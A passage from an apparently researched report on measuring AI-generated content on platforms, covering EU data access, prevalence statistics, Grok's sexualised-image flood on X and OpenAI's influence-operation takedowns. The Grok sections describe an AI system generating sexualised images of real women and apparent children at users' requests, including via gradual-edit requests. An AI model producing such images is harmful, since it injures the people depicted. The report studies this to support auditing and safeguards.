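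After 18 months on an EU-supported pilot of the system, researchers warned in *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) that significant barriers remained. In *If at first you don’t succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe some that they encountered. On 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened, their team of three asked for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied through the Dutch regulator, but its assessment turned out to be only an opinion, and the decision was up to the Irish regulator.

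The deciding authority rejected the team's request on 19 February 2026. The team had failed five of the seven criteria, including proof that they were researchers, although all of them worked full-time at universities. They had submitted documents in a language that was not one of the authority's official languages. Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves, and advise applicants to treat the request as a legal procedure and involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start. Their advice is useful, but the team failed even though two of its members had taken part in a pilot of the system, so the process will probably favour large universities with legal departments.

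*Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026) reports that regulators had received 49 data access applications by 19 May 2026. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that no researcher had yet obtained access. In *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a briefing from around the middle of the year, the law firm Matheson said the Irish regulator's first formal request to a platform was still to come. Even an approval that summer would have left little time to finish a study by December, so almost everything researchers know about AI content on these platforms still comes from public data.

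### The fine on X

The Commission has enforced the right to public data more forcefully. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, which according to EU Reporter was the first non-compliance decision under the Act. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) attributes €40 million of this to blocked research access. The rest was for X's advertising archive and its paid blue checkmarks, the kind of badge that helped the fake image of a Pentagon explosion spread.

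The Commission found that X interpreted eligibility too narrowly, reviewed applications badly, set tight quotas and prohibited researchers from collecting public data independently. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* adds that platforms may not restrict research through pricing or reject applicants because of their affiliation or location. X objected on confidentiality grounds, but Bekavac and Palmieri reply that it was selling equivalent data to anyone who paid for its commercial API, which seems to defeat the objection.

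On 16 July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply with the Digital Services Act. X promised eligible researchers free access to data and faster decisions, and agreed to stop prohibiting them by contract from scraping (automatically collecting) public data from the site. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) gives X until mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan, after which X must submit an external audit. The board of national regulators considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the audit, but the Commission accepted it after clarifying several points.

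X has promised "appropriate volumes of data" without defining them, and can still try to block scraping by technical means. Bekavac and Palmieri want the auditor to compare what the API returns with what users see, as Bekavac and Mayer did for TikTok and Instagram. Without such a test, X could approve every applicant, supply only half the posts, and still pass its audit.

The fine may be annulled. X's owner, Elon Musk, is challenging it, and the US government has announced that it will join the challenge (Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*). The EU responded in September that it would pursue the money (France 24's *The EU vows to pursue a €120 million fine on X*, 2026). The case also matters for other platforms, because the Commission has preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta breached the same duty to share public data.

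### Estimating a share when nobody knows which posts are AI-made

Even complete access to platform data would not give researchers a list of AI-generated posts, because the platforms don't have one. Researchers have to estimate prevalence, the share of content that is of a given kind, from a sample.

Researchers first have to define the population, for example all public videos that accounts in the EU posted in October 2026, and decide what counts as AI-generated. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a study of how to credit AI's role in posts, includes anything that generative AI created or modified, even in part. The art site Pixiv counts only work in which AI carried out all or most of the production. If someone uses AI to remove a stranger from a holiday photo, the photo is AI-generated by the first definition but not by the second. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which quotes Pixiv's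 rule, examined 27 platforms and found no clear or consistent definitions across them. Two platforms with identical content could therefore report very different shares of AI-generated content.

The next step is to draw a random sample, in which every post has a known chance of selection, which searching for popular hashtags doesn't provide. Researchers should also save posts soon after they appear, before deletions change the mix of posts. If about 5% of posts have some trait, a sample of roughly 1,800 will usually estimate that share to within one percentage point.

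Researchers then run a classifier, which may be software or trained reviewers, and count the posts it flags. That count includes mistakes in both directions, which this formula corrects:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The observed share is the proportion of posts the classifier flags. Sensitivity is the proportion of AI-made posts it flags, and specificity is the proportion of human-made posts it correctly leaves alone. The formula follows from the fact that the flagged posts consist of AI-made posts the classifier caught and human-made posts it got wrong:

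observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

If a classifier with 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity flags 5% of posts, the true share of AI-generated posts is (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.77, or about 2.6%. In a sample of 10,000 posts, about 260 would be AI-generated. The classifier would catch 208 of them and wrongly flag 292 of the 9,740 human-made posts, so most of its 500 flags would be false.

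Small changes in specificity make a large difference when AI-made posts are rare:

| Specificity | Estimated true share, with 5% flagged and 80% sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 99% | 5.1% |
| 98% | 3.8% |
| 97% | 2.6% |
| 96% | 1.3% |
| 95% | 0% |

At 95% specificity, false alarms alone would explain every flag. At 94%, the formula gives a negative share, which means that the specificity estimate is too low for this sample or chance has distorted the count. Sensitivity matters much less here. With specificity at 97%, raising sensitivity from 80% to 100% only lowers the estimate from 2.6% to 2.1%.

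Researchers therefore need to measure specificity on posts they know people wrote, preferably from the same platform. Posts from before ChatGPT's release are a good source, although slang and topics have changed since. Checking about 1,100 of them would establish a specificity of 97% to within one percentage point. Even then, the true share of AI-generated posts could be anywhere from 1.3% to 3.8%, before accounting for sampling error in the main sample.

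### The errors of different signals

Text detectors look for statistical patterns in the writing. A watermark is a pattern that the generating model hides in its output. A provenance label records how someone made a file, either through the creator's own declaration or through signed data attached to the file, such as the Content Credentials standard. Account-behaviour signals include how often and at what hours an account posts, and whether it moves in step with others. These methods fail in different ways:

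| Signal | AI content it tends to miss | What it tends to flag wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Text detector | Short posts, and drafts that a person has reworked | Formulaic or widely copied human writing |
| Watermark | Output from models that add no watermark, or with the watermark damaged by editing | Very little, unless someone forges the mark |
| Provenance label | Undeclared content, and copies that have lost the attached data | Real photos with a trivial AI edit |
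| Account behaviour | AI text posted by hand at a normal pace | People who schedule posts, and bots that share human writing |

Counts based on watermarks or provenance labels are usually a minimum, because both methods have few false alarms but miss a lot of AI-generated content. They also tend to miss deceptive content more often. An artist may willingly declare an AI-made video, while the contractor in the invented election campaign would declare nothing and could use an open-weight model that adds no watermark. A labelling system might therefore catch 80% of all AI videos but hardly any of the deceptive ones. The correction formula can't correct for this if researchers measured sensitivity on ordinary content.

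The best approach is probably to accept reliable labels and run a detector, with human checks, on a random sample of unlabelled content. Behaviour signals are more useful for finding coordinated accounts than for counting AI content, since they detect automation whether or not AI wrote the posts.

### AI-written comments on Reddit

In *Machines in the Crowd*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) collected 38 million comments from 2022 to 2024 from 51 large Reddit communities. To detect AI-written text, they used Fast-DetectGPT, which compares the probability a small language model assigns to a text with the probabilities it assigns to altered versions. To limit false positives, they dropped comments shorter than 250 tokens (roughly 190 words), which left nine million, and counted a comment as AI-written only if the detector put the probability at 99% or more.

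They found little AI text overall, but some communities had sharp peaks:

| Community | Highest monthly share of long comments flagged | Month |
|---|---|---|
| r/teenagers | 8.5% | February 2023 |
| r/malefashionadvice | 7.7% | July 2023 |
| r/askscience | 6.3% | July 2023 |
| r/funny | 3.1% | May 2023 |
| r/politics | 1.3% | September 2023 |

La Cava and colleagues call their estimate very conservative, and it may be, since a strict threshold misses a lot of AI text. But a strict threshold doesn't guarantee a low rate of false alarms. If the detector wrongly flagged 1.3% of human comments, it would produce the peak measured in r/politics even if the subreddit contained no AI text. They also describe r/teenagers as having a high share throughout the period, which they attribute to young people's curiosity about new tools. The period begins almost eleven months before ChatGPT's release, so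 a high share in those early months would more likely mean that the detector was flagging something else, such as jokes that users paste repeatedly.

The strict length limit removed about three quarters of the comments, so the study also can't show how common AI text is among the short replies that make up most of Reddit. No discussion forum's monthly share of AI text exceeded 1.3%, the peak in r/politics. These forums included r/changemyview, where the Zurich experiment began in November 2024. Either the experiment's comments were too few to push the forum's share above 1.3%, or the detector missed many of them.

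### TikTok's 75.7 million labels

In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) write that TikTok's risk report counts 75.7 million videos labelled as AI-generated between April 2025 and March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. They found it unclear whether this was all the synthetic content on TikTok. The count is almost certainly incomplete, because no labelling system catches everything.

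Estimating the number of AI videos on TikTok from the 75.7 million labeled ones requires knowing how many labels are correct and what share of AI videos they cover. If nine in ten labels were correct and they covered 60% of AI videos, the true number would be 75.7 million × 0.9 / 0.6, or about 114 million. If they covered only 20%, it would be about 341 million. Calculating the share of new videos that are AI-generated also requires the total number of new videos in the same countries and months.

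Growth in the count is just as hard to interpret. In September 2025, TikTok (2025) reported 8.7 million AI videos labelled by their creators and about 5.5 million labelled automatically, so automatic labels made up 39% of the total. That share may have risen to 70% in the later report because TikTok's detection improved, creators became less willing to declare AI use, or the mix of videos changed. The two reports may also cover different regions and lengths of time.

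Counting AI-generated videos at the services that make them doesn't show how many reach a given platform. *Measured from the feed* (2026) uses providers' figures and its own measurements to estimate that eight AI video services generate about 6.2 billion videos a year, more than half of them from Grok's generator. For one of the services, OpenAI's Sora, the researchers crawled the public feed for 54 days and recorded 3.3 million videos, a rate of 22 million a year. Videos labelled as AI-generated on TikTok equal about 1.2% of the 6.2 billion, but this isn't TikTok's detection rate, because people never post many of the videos they generate and post others elsewhere.

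TikTok could supply most of the missing evidence by checking a random sample of its unlabelled videos. If it had ten billion of them and 1% of the sample were AI-made, that would imply about 100 million unlabelled AI videos, more than the 75.7 million it labelled in the whole year. A sample of 10,000 videos would be large enough to detect a share of that size, and checking it would take far less work than the labelling did.

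### Counting views and judging harm

AI's share of posts can be very different from its share of views. If 100 of 1,000 videos are AI-made, and each of those gets 50 views while each of the others gets 1,000, AI makes up 10% of the videos but only 0.6% of the views. If one of the AI-made videos instead gets two million views, AI's share of views rises to 69%.

If one video has two million views and accounts for most of the total, a small random sample of posts would probably miss it, but a random sample of views would almost certainly include it many times. Platforms can draw a sample of views from their exposure logs. Outsiders can approximate one by selecting posts with probability proportional to their views, but they need timely view counts and access to posts that have since disappeared. They also have to check the classifier separately on popular posts, since misclassifying that video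 would ruin the estimate.

Even a perfect count of views of AI-made content would not measure harm. AI-made content includes translations, product pictures, cartoons and openly labelled satire. On Reddit, La Cava and colleagues found AI text concentrated in communities for technical knowledge and social support, where much of it may have been meant to help. Human-made posts can also be as false as deepfakes. To measure harm, researchers have to classify AI-made posts by whether they are false, impersonate someone or hide who is behind them. They also have to classify a sample of human-made posts in the same way to tell whether the AI-made posts are any worse.

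A harmful campaign can also be too small to noticeably affect prevalence. The contractor's team writes 300 posts a day with the model. On a platform with 50 million new posts a day, that is about one post in 167,000, so a random sample of 10,000 would almost certainly contain none of them. Sampling only the feeds of young voters in the two target regions would improve the odds, but investigators would do better to start from a suspicious account and follow its connections.

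## Auditing a model built into a platform: Grok on X

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, the company that owns X. It has been part of X since 2024, and users can now mention @grok in a public thread and get a public reply, sometimes with an image. Every image the account posts is AI-generated, so researchers only have to judge what the images show and don't need a detector to find AI content.

Making a sexual deepfake used to take four steps: finding a tool, getting a photo of the victim, generating the fake in private and posting it somewhere. On X, one public reply can do all four, as Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) point out in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) found that 95% of a sample of 50,000 posts mentioning @grok were replies, nearly all of them under somebody else's post. If a user asks @grok to undress a woman in a photo she has posted, the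 image appears below her own post, where she and her followers are likely to see it.

Testing the model and the platform separately would miss much of this. A test of the model alone would score a bikini edit the same whether it stayed in a private chat or appeared under the victim's post. An assessment of the platform alone would focus on controls for uploaded content. According to AI Forensics' policy brief *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), one of X's controls compares images with digital fingerprints of known abuse material, but a newly generated image has no fingerprint on file.

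### The flood and the restrictions

In August 2025, xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" that let users generate nudity on Grok's own website. Requests for @grok to undress people on X grew through December. On 29 December, X offered users a feature for altering real photos, and two days later X's owner, Elon Musk, shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini.

*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, The New York Times, 2026) reports more than 4.4 million images from @grok between 31 December and 8 January, about fourteen times the 311,762 in the previous nine days. These totals can't show how much the feature and Musk's post each contributed to the increase, because the two came too close together.

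Users could get sexualized images of teenagers from Grok without tricking it. Bouchaud describes teenagers who posted photos of themselves and asked for innocent edits, such as being shown as a ballerina. Other users then asked for the same girl in a bikini or in an explicitly sexual pose, and Grok produced the images.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 January | French authorities opened an investigation |
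| 8 January | The European Commission ordered X to keep its internal records about Grok until the end of the year |
| 9 January | X limited image generation through @grok to paying users |
| 12 January | The UK regulator Ofcom opened an investigation; Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok |
| 14 January | California's attorney general opened an investigation; X added limits on editing real people into revealing clothing |
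| 26 January | The Commission opened a formal investigation |

News coverage also quoted an "apology" from Grok for an image of two young girls. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) points out that Grok generated the text at a user's request and that xAI had not posted it. Auditors should not treat such text as a company's admission or evidence of what went wrong.

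AI Forensics, the research group Bouchaud works with, also measured the share of @grok's images that showed people in minimal attire before and after the first restriction. The share was around half between 25 December and 1 January, and below 10% on 13 and 14 January. Much of the fall therefore came before or just as X introduced its second set of limits. Paying users made 22% of the images before 9 January and virtually all of them afterwards, so the paywall may have contributed to the fall by changing who requested images. X may also have added safeguards without announcing them.

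The restrictions applied to @grok on X, but Grok's own website and app still produced sexualised images, some far more explicit than those on X. An audit of X alone would have recorded an improvement while missing the worst output from the same company's tools.

### Why the counts differ

The most widely quoted figure, three million sexualised images, is an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that researches and campaigns against online abuse. CCDH randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that @grok posted over 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the calculation: 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) were sexualised, which implies 3,002,712 in total.

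Conger and colleagues reached a lower figure of at least 1.8 million. They ran two AI models, one to find women and one to find sexual content, on 525,000 images and checked a selection by hand.

| Count | Period | Images examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December – 1 January | 20,000 | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% |
| CCDH | 29 December – 8 January | 20,000 | Anyone in a sexual pose or situation, or in underwear, swimwear or similar | 65% |
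| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January, extended to 31 December – 8 January | 525,000 | Women, in images that were sexual | At least 41% |

Much of the 1.2 million gap between the two totals exists because CCDH also counted men and children. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* gives CCDH's figure for women as almost two million, which would nearly close the gap. Bouchaud's sample suggests a higher figure, since 81% of the people in minimal attire were women. If the same was true of CCDH's three million images, about 2.4 million showed women, which would leave 600,000 of the gap unexplained.

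The different dates explain little of the gap. CCDH's two extra days added only about 200,000 images, of which perhaps 100,000 were sexualised pictures of women. The rest of the gap probably comes from the different definitions and the Times's cautious method. CCDH counted ordinary swimwear, while the Times used a model to detect sexual content, which may have missed many plain bikini pictures.

Sampling error explains little of the difference between the two counts. With a sample of 20,000 images, CCDH's estimate of three million has a margin of error of only about 30,000 either way. A larger sample would have narrowed that margin, but it would not have settled whether a picture of someone in a swimsuit should be counted.

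Neither count shows how many of the people depicted had consented. CCDH did not examine the prompts or the original photos, so its total may include images of invented people, edits people made to their own pictures, and edits of photos that were already revealing. The OECD's incident record, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), nevertheless describes all three million images as non-consensual. Many probably were, given how people were using the feature, but CCDH's data can't show how many.

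Early counts from part of the stream are even harder to compare. Indicator reports that Copyleaks, a company that detects AI content, found roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December. CCDH's total works out at 190 sexualised images a minute, but Copyleaks counted only images it considered non-consensual, in the part of the stream it observed, and called its estimate conservative.

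The marginal effect is also uncertain, because apps for undressing people in photos existed long before this feature. Conger and colleagues compare Grok with Mr. Deepfakes, a forum that hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos at its peak in 2023. The comparison mixes videos with images and explicit material with swimwear. Still, a fourteenfold rise in nine days suggests that many users would not have sought out a specialised tool. X could estimate how many by checking whether the users who made these images had previously posted similar ones from elsewhere.

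### The estimate for children

In its sample, CCDH identified 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children. Each sampled image represents about 231 others, which gives an estimate of 23,338 such images. Another random sample could plausibly have contained as few as 81 or as many as 121, so the 95% range is roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

Classification errors would widen that range. If the software missed a fifth of such images, the sample contained about 126, and the estimate rises to 29,000. If it wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the other images, about 20 of the 101 were mistakes, and the estimate falls to around 19,000. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) reports that CCDH combined AI classification with manual review. Reviewing flagged images can remove false positives, but it doesn't find images the software missed. Reviewers also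 have to guess from a picture whether someone is 17 or 19.

Google's Gemini model judged that 2% of the images in Bouchaud's sample showed someone aged 18 or younger, and a manual check of these found 30 with girls or young women in minimal attire. That is 0.15% of the sample, compared with 0.5% in CCDH's. Applied to 4.6 million images, both rates imply thousands of images, with Bouchaud's giving about 7,000. The two studies don't contradict each other, because Bouchaud's sample came from earlier dates and used a narrower category.

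CCDH also checked how many of the 101 images were still on X on 15 January. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, 29% were, and some images remained available at their direct web addresses after the posts were gone. Because the sample was small, the true share still online could be from about 20% to 38%. X could have calculated the exact share. It could also have counted how many people had seen each image, which none of these studies measured.

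### After the restrictions

Fontana and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, studied @grok from 19 February to 27 March 2026, after both sets of restrictions. X had turned down their application for research data in late 2025. They used ten accounts of their own to load Grok's public replies at random times, which they acknowledge probably broke X's rules. They collected two million conversations, including 50,041 in which Grok had generated an image that was still available.

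An open-weight AI model flagged 2,643 conversations as cases where a user asked Grok for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok produced one. A researcher reviewed all of them and confirmed 1,526, which is 3.05% of all the conversations in the sample. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture, and excluding these lowers the share to 2.94%.

The published range of 2.94% to 3.05% reflects only that doubt about consent, so it makes the estimate look more certain than it is. To check the model, three researchers labelled 100 flagged and 100 unflagged conversations. The model's sensitivity in this sample was about 98%, with one missed case among the 100 unflagged conversations. At that rate, it would have missed about 470 cases among the 47,398 unflagged conversations in the full dataset, and the real share would be 4%. One miss in 100 is too little evidence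 to estimate the rate precisely, and a share well above 5% is possible. Checking 2,000 unflagged conversations would have given a much better estimate, though Fontana and colleagues had good reason to limit how much of this material people had to view.

CCDH's 65% and this study's 3% measure different things, so the gap between them does not show a twentyfold improvement. Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests to sexualise a real person, whereas CCDH counted any sexualised picture, whatever the request. The study also has no data from before the restrictions. It found cases throughout the five weeks, and the daily share once exceeded 6%, so X's limits did not stop the practice.

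The requests show why blocking words such as "naked" would not be enough. In about 60% of the confirmed conversations, users asked Grok to make clothing more revealing, and in 54% they asked for a sexualised outfit, such as a bunny suit. Some users supplied a second picture and asked Grok to transfer the clothing. Others asked for transparent fabric, a different pose or a series of small changes. Three quarters of the conversations combined at least two kinds of request.

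Nine of the 839 people who made such requests accounted for a fifth of the cases. Suspending them would have helped, but 669 people appeared only once, so X could not have solved the problem by banning repeat offenders. Most targets, 81%, were women or presented as feminine. The study classified 23% as private individuals, but the model it used assigned people's public roles correctly only 52% of the time, so that figure is at best a rough estimate.

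Even a perfect audit of @grok would miss some of the sexual deepfakes on X. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh describes posts promoting tools for digitally undressing neighbours or acquaintances, and writes that X blocked AlgorithmWatch's research into the problem.

### X's risk reports

*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) finds that none of X's first three annual risk reports under the Act mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. X classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it in the reports.

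In its third report, from August 2025, X (2025) wrote that all its products go through safety checks before deployment and that it assesses features likely to have a critical impact. The report covers July 2024 to June 2025, so X could not have assessed in it the editing feature launched in December. But Grok was already part of X during that period, and X listed generative AI as a source of risk without mentioning Grok. An assessment of the editing feature written before its launch would be more important, and the Commission is investigating whether X produced one.

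X's 2026 report goes somewhat further. According to Scott and Jahangir, X acknowledged that AI features can make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce, but mostly treated it as content made elsewhere. That is hard to defend after January. A platform that treats these images as outside content will focus on detecting uploads, even though it could prevent its own tool from making them.

X's public position is that users are responsible. According to TechSpot, an X spokesperson said that anyone who prompts Grok to make illegal content will face the same consequences as someone who uploads it. X also said it had zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", which doesn't contradict CCDH's estimate, because CCDH also counted images of children in swimwear and underwear. Vergnolle overstates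 the estimate by describing it as "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse material, because the sampling range extends below 23,000 and CCDH's category is broader than the legal one in many countries.

X has more control over abusive images requested from @grok than platforms usually have over what their users post. The service can refuse a request before the image exists, whereas X has to find a deepfake that someone has uploaded. Punishing users who request abusive images is therefore reasonable, but it doesn't answer the complaint about X.

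The Commission wrote in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that the risks "seem to have materialised". It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced them, including their effects on gender-based violence and well-being. The case was still open more than ten months later, in early December 2026.

Grok's own website and app fall outside that investigation because the Digital Services Act does not currently cover them. xAI has signed the safety chapter of the AI Act's Code of Practice, which AI Forensics interprets as a commitment to identify risks from child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. AI Forensics wants the AI Office to investigate on that basis, which could allow one assessment to cover both versions of Grok.

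A new EU ban on AI "nudification" apps also took effect on 2 December, with fines of up to €35 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). Vergnolle questions whether Europe needs more rules when it could enforce the ones it has. The Grok case supports her point for X, but a ban on the tools could also reach services the Digital Services Act does not cover.

### Tests before launch

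X had good reason to expect this misuse. MediaLaws' *The Commission Moves on Grok* describes non-consensual sexual imagery as a well-documented risk of generative AI, and users were already making such requests before the editing feature arrived. Because xAI and X belong to the same company, it could have tested the whole process in a private copy of the service:

1. **Plain requests.** Adult volunteers supply photos, and testers ask for bikinis, underwear and transparent clothing, along with harmless edits such as a winter coat or a new background. If the model produced even half the sexualised edits, the chance of 20 requests in a row failing to reveal the problem would be about one in a million.
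2. **Photos of children.** Testers cannot lawfully generate sexualised images of children to see whether the model will do it. They can disconnect the image generator and check whether the safeguards recognise that a photo shows a child and block the edit. The safeguards should also block cases where the person's age is unclear.
3. **Gradual edits.** Testers start with an ordinary photo and change the clothes, fabric and pose one step at a time, sometimes supplying a second picture. They judge the final image against the original, because each request may look harmless by itself.
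4. **Someone else's photo.** One test account posts a volunteer's picture and another asks @grok to edit it. X knows which account posted the photo, so it could compare a version that accepts edits from anyone with one that requires the poster's permission. A determined user could copy the photo and post it again, and the test should include that too.
5. **Complaints.** Volunteers report the resulting images while the company measures how long removal takes and whether copies stay online. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 audit in which X removed none of the images reported as non-consensual nudity within three weeks, but quickly removed images reported for copyright. X could not safely assume that removal would make up for weak safeguards.

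X would also have needed to test what happened if the feature became popular. During the flood, @grok posted about 490,000 images a day. If 65% were sexualised and a moderator needed 30 seconds for each of those, reviewing a day's sexualised images would take about 330 people working eight-hour shifts. Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. At that volume, the company would have to block most harmful edits automatically before they appeared.

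If the feature had passed these tests, X could have released it to 1% of users first. At the late-December rate, before the surge, those users would have generated roughly 350 images a day, few enough for staff to check every one. If half were sexualised, staff would have seen about 175 of those on the first day. X's view records would also have shown how many people saw each image before anyone reported it.

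The company should have decided in advance what result would stop the release and who could switch the feature off. Nine days passed between Musk's bikini post and the first restriction. At the average rate during the surge, switching the feature off one day earlier would have prevented about 490,000 images, about 320,000 of which met CCDH's definition of sexualised.

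## Tracing influence operations from logs to audiences

Grok posted its images publicly under its own name, so auditors could find and count them. Influence operators try to make their posts look like everyone else's, and investigators usually expose these operations one at a time. A model developer has an unusual advantage because it can read what the operators asked its model for and then look for the results online.

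### From a lead to a ban

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, which describes itself as an "expert community" based in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers most of the steps of a typical investigation:

1. Find a lead. This case began with AI-generated social media posts. Leads can also come from automatic flags on suspicious requests, or from platforms and journalists.
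2. Group the accounts. The operators wrote their prompts in Russian, worked on the same institute and connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. Any of this could be innocent, but they also told ChatGPT to remove linguistic clues that they were Russian.
3. List the tasks. Most requests were for posts promoting the institute's articles or for replies to Substack users. One operator wrote posts for a German Telegram channel that criticised Ukraine and the German government. Another made logos for a dozen Telegram channels and asked for Russian summaries of their activity.
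4. Match outputs to posts. OpenAI found the generated text on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. A long passage that matches word for word is strong evidence, while a short slogan could be a coincidence. If nothing matches, the operator may have rewritten the text or sent it privately.
5. Examine the rest of the campaign. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies from elsewhere. The site credited one, on migration, to an Australian professor of food science.
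6. Attribute the operation to someone.
7. Rate how far it spread.
8. Ban the accounts and share the evidence. Meta reviewed what OpenAI sent and disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram, according to Brandt, in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*.

Attribution can identify only a country, or also an organisation and whoever is paying it. OpenAI concluded that the Burke Institute accounts very likely originated in Russia, but it couldn't determine how the operators were connected to a handful of real people in Israel who may have represented the institute. The institute disputed Le Monde's coverage in an unsigned statement. Brandt points out that the statement didn't address UNICEF's denial of the partnership claimed on the institute's website.

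Platform data can help locate an operator whose VPN hides their location from the developer. In an Iranian case that OpenAI reported in October, the operation invented journalists, one of whom had accounts on X and Instagram. X's public account information showed a connection through a "West Asia android app", and Instagram's information placed the account there in Iran (The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026)).

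### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI rates the spread of each operation on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised in 2020 while working at Graphika, a company that maps networks of online accounts. Nimmo is now OpenAI's principal investigator. The scale has six categories:

| Category | How far the operation has spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It stays within one community on one platform | "Tech and Tariffs", Chinese comments and cartoons on X about US trade policy (June 2026) |
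| 2 | It uses several platforms without reaching real communities there, or reaches several communities on one platform | "Data Center Bandwagon", Chinese posts about US electricity prices (June 2026) |
| 3 | It reaches real communities on several platforms | The Burke Institute campaign, at the low end (August 2026) |
| 4 | Media outside its own network carry its content | "Bogus Bylines", Iranian articles under invented names (October 2026) |
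| 5 | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people amplify it | "Dark Clark", a Russian operation in Latin America (October 2026) |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | Russian-run Facebook pages that drew rival crowds to an Islamic centre in Houston (May 2016) |

The Houston protests took place before the scale existed, but they fit its top category because real people turned up. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI rated the two June campaigns 1 and 2. OpenAI's own report puts "Tech and Tariffs" in Category 1, so "Data Center Bandwagon" is in Category 2.

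The scale is useful because investigators can apply it without private view counts. It also discourages them from treating followers as an audience. In an earlier case called "Vague Focus", an X account had 17,000 followers, but it had tweeted for only three days after its creation in 2014, under another name, and then stayed silent until mid-2024. OpenAI judged that it had probably been hijacked and rated the public part of the operation at the low end of Category 2. "Helgoland Bite" had an X account with over 27,000 followers, but OpenAI rated the operation no higher than Category 2 because it found little authentic engagement.

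A high category doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. A politician can repeat a false story to an audience that already believed it, or respond by condemning it. The categories are also ranks rather than quantities, so Category 4 isn't twice as bad as Category 2, and an average across operations isn't meaningful. A campaign with ten million views inside one community could rank below one that got a single article into a small newspaper.

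A rating can also rest on little evidence. OpenAI assigned Category 4 to "Sponsored Discontent", a Chinese operation that planted articles in Latin American media, although it couldn't establish how many people had engaged with the articles. It declined to rate the covert activity in "Vague Focus" because it had too little evidence. A low rating may simply mean that the developer banned the accounts early.

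OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. It has concluded that operations whose content appears in real media outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. This is plausible, but it is partly true by definition if reach is measured on the Breakout Scale, because appearing in a media outlet puts an operation in Category 4.

### What ChatGPT added to four operations

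The scale applies to a whole operation, including everything people did without AI. To estimate the marginal risk, an evaluator has to look at what the operators used the model for and how else they could have done it.

| Operation | Main uses of ChatGPT | Work done without ChatGPT | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Clark | Reports to a superior; some fake documents and scripts | Running a front organisation; most of its original research | 5 |
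| Bogus Bylines | Polishing articles; pitches to editors; comments | Maintaining the seven invented journalists' accounts | 4 for articles, 2 for comments |
| Burke Institute | Promotional posts, replies and logos | A website of mostly copied articles; a "sovereignty index" | Low 3 |
| Data Center Bandwagon | Comments, comic strips, code and work reports | Posting through fake accounts on X | 2 |

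OpenAI published the "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines" cases on 8 October in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. "Dark Clark" was the first operation OpenAI had placed in Category 5. Its operators appear to have controlled a front called the Social Research Center through an invented person, Mia Clark. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the centre presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. The centre employed local people who apparently produced most of its original content and seem not to have known they were working for Russians.

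The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign content with its models. However, Antoniuk reports that they did use ChatGPT for fake leaked documents and for scripts of audio recordings, some of which circulated online. At least some of the operation's false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

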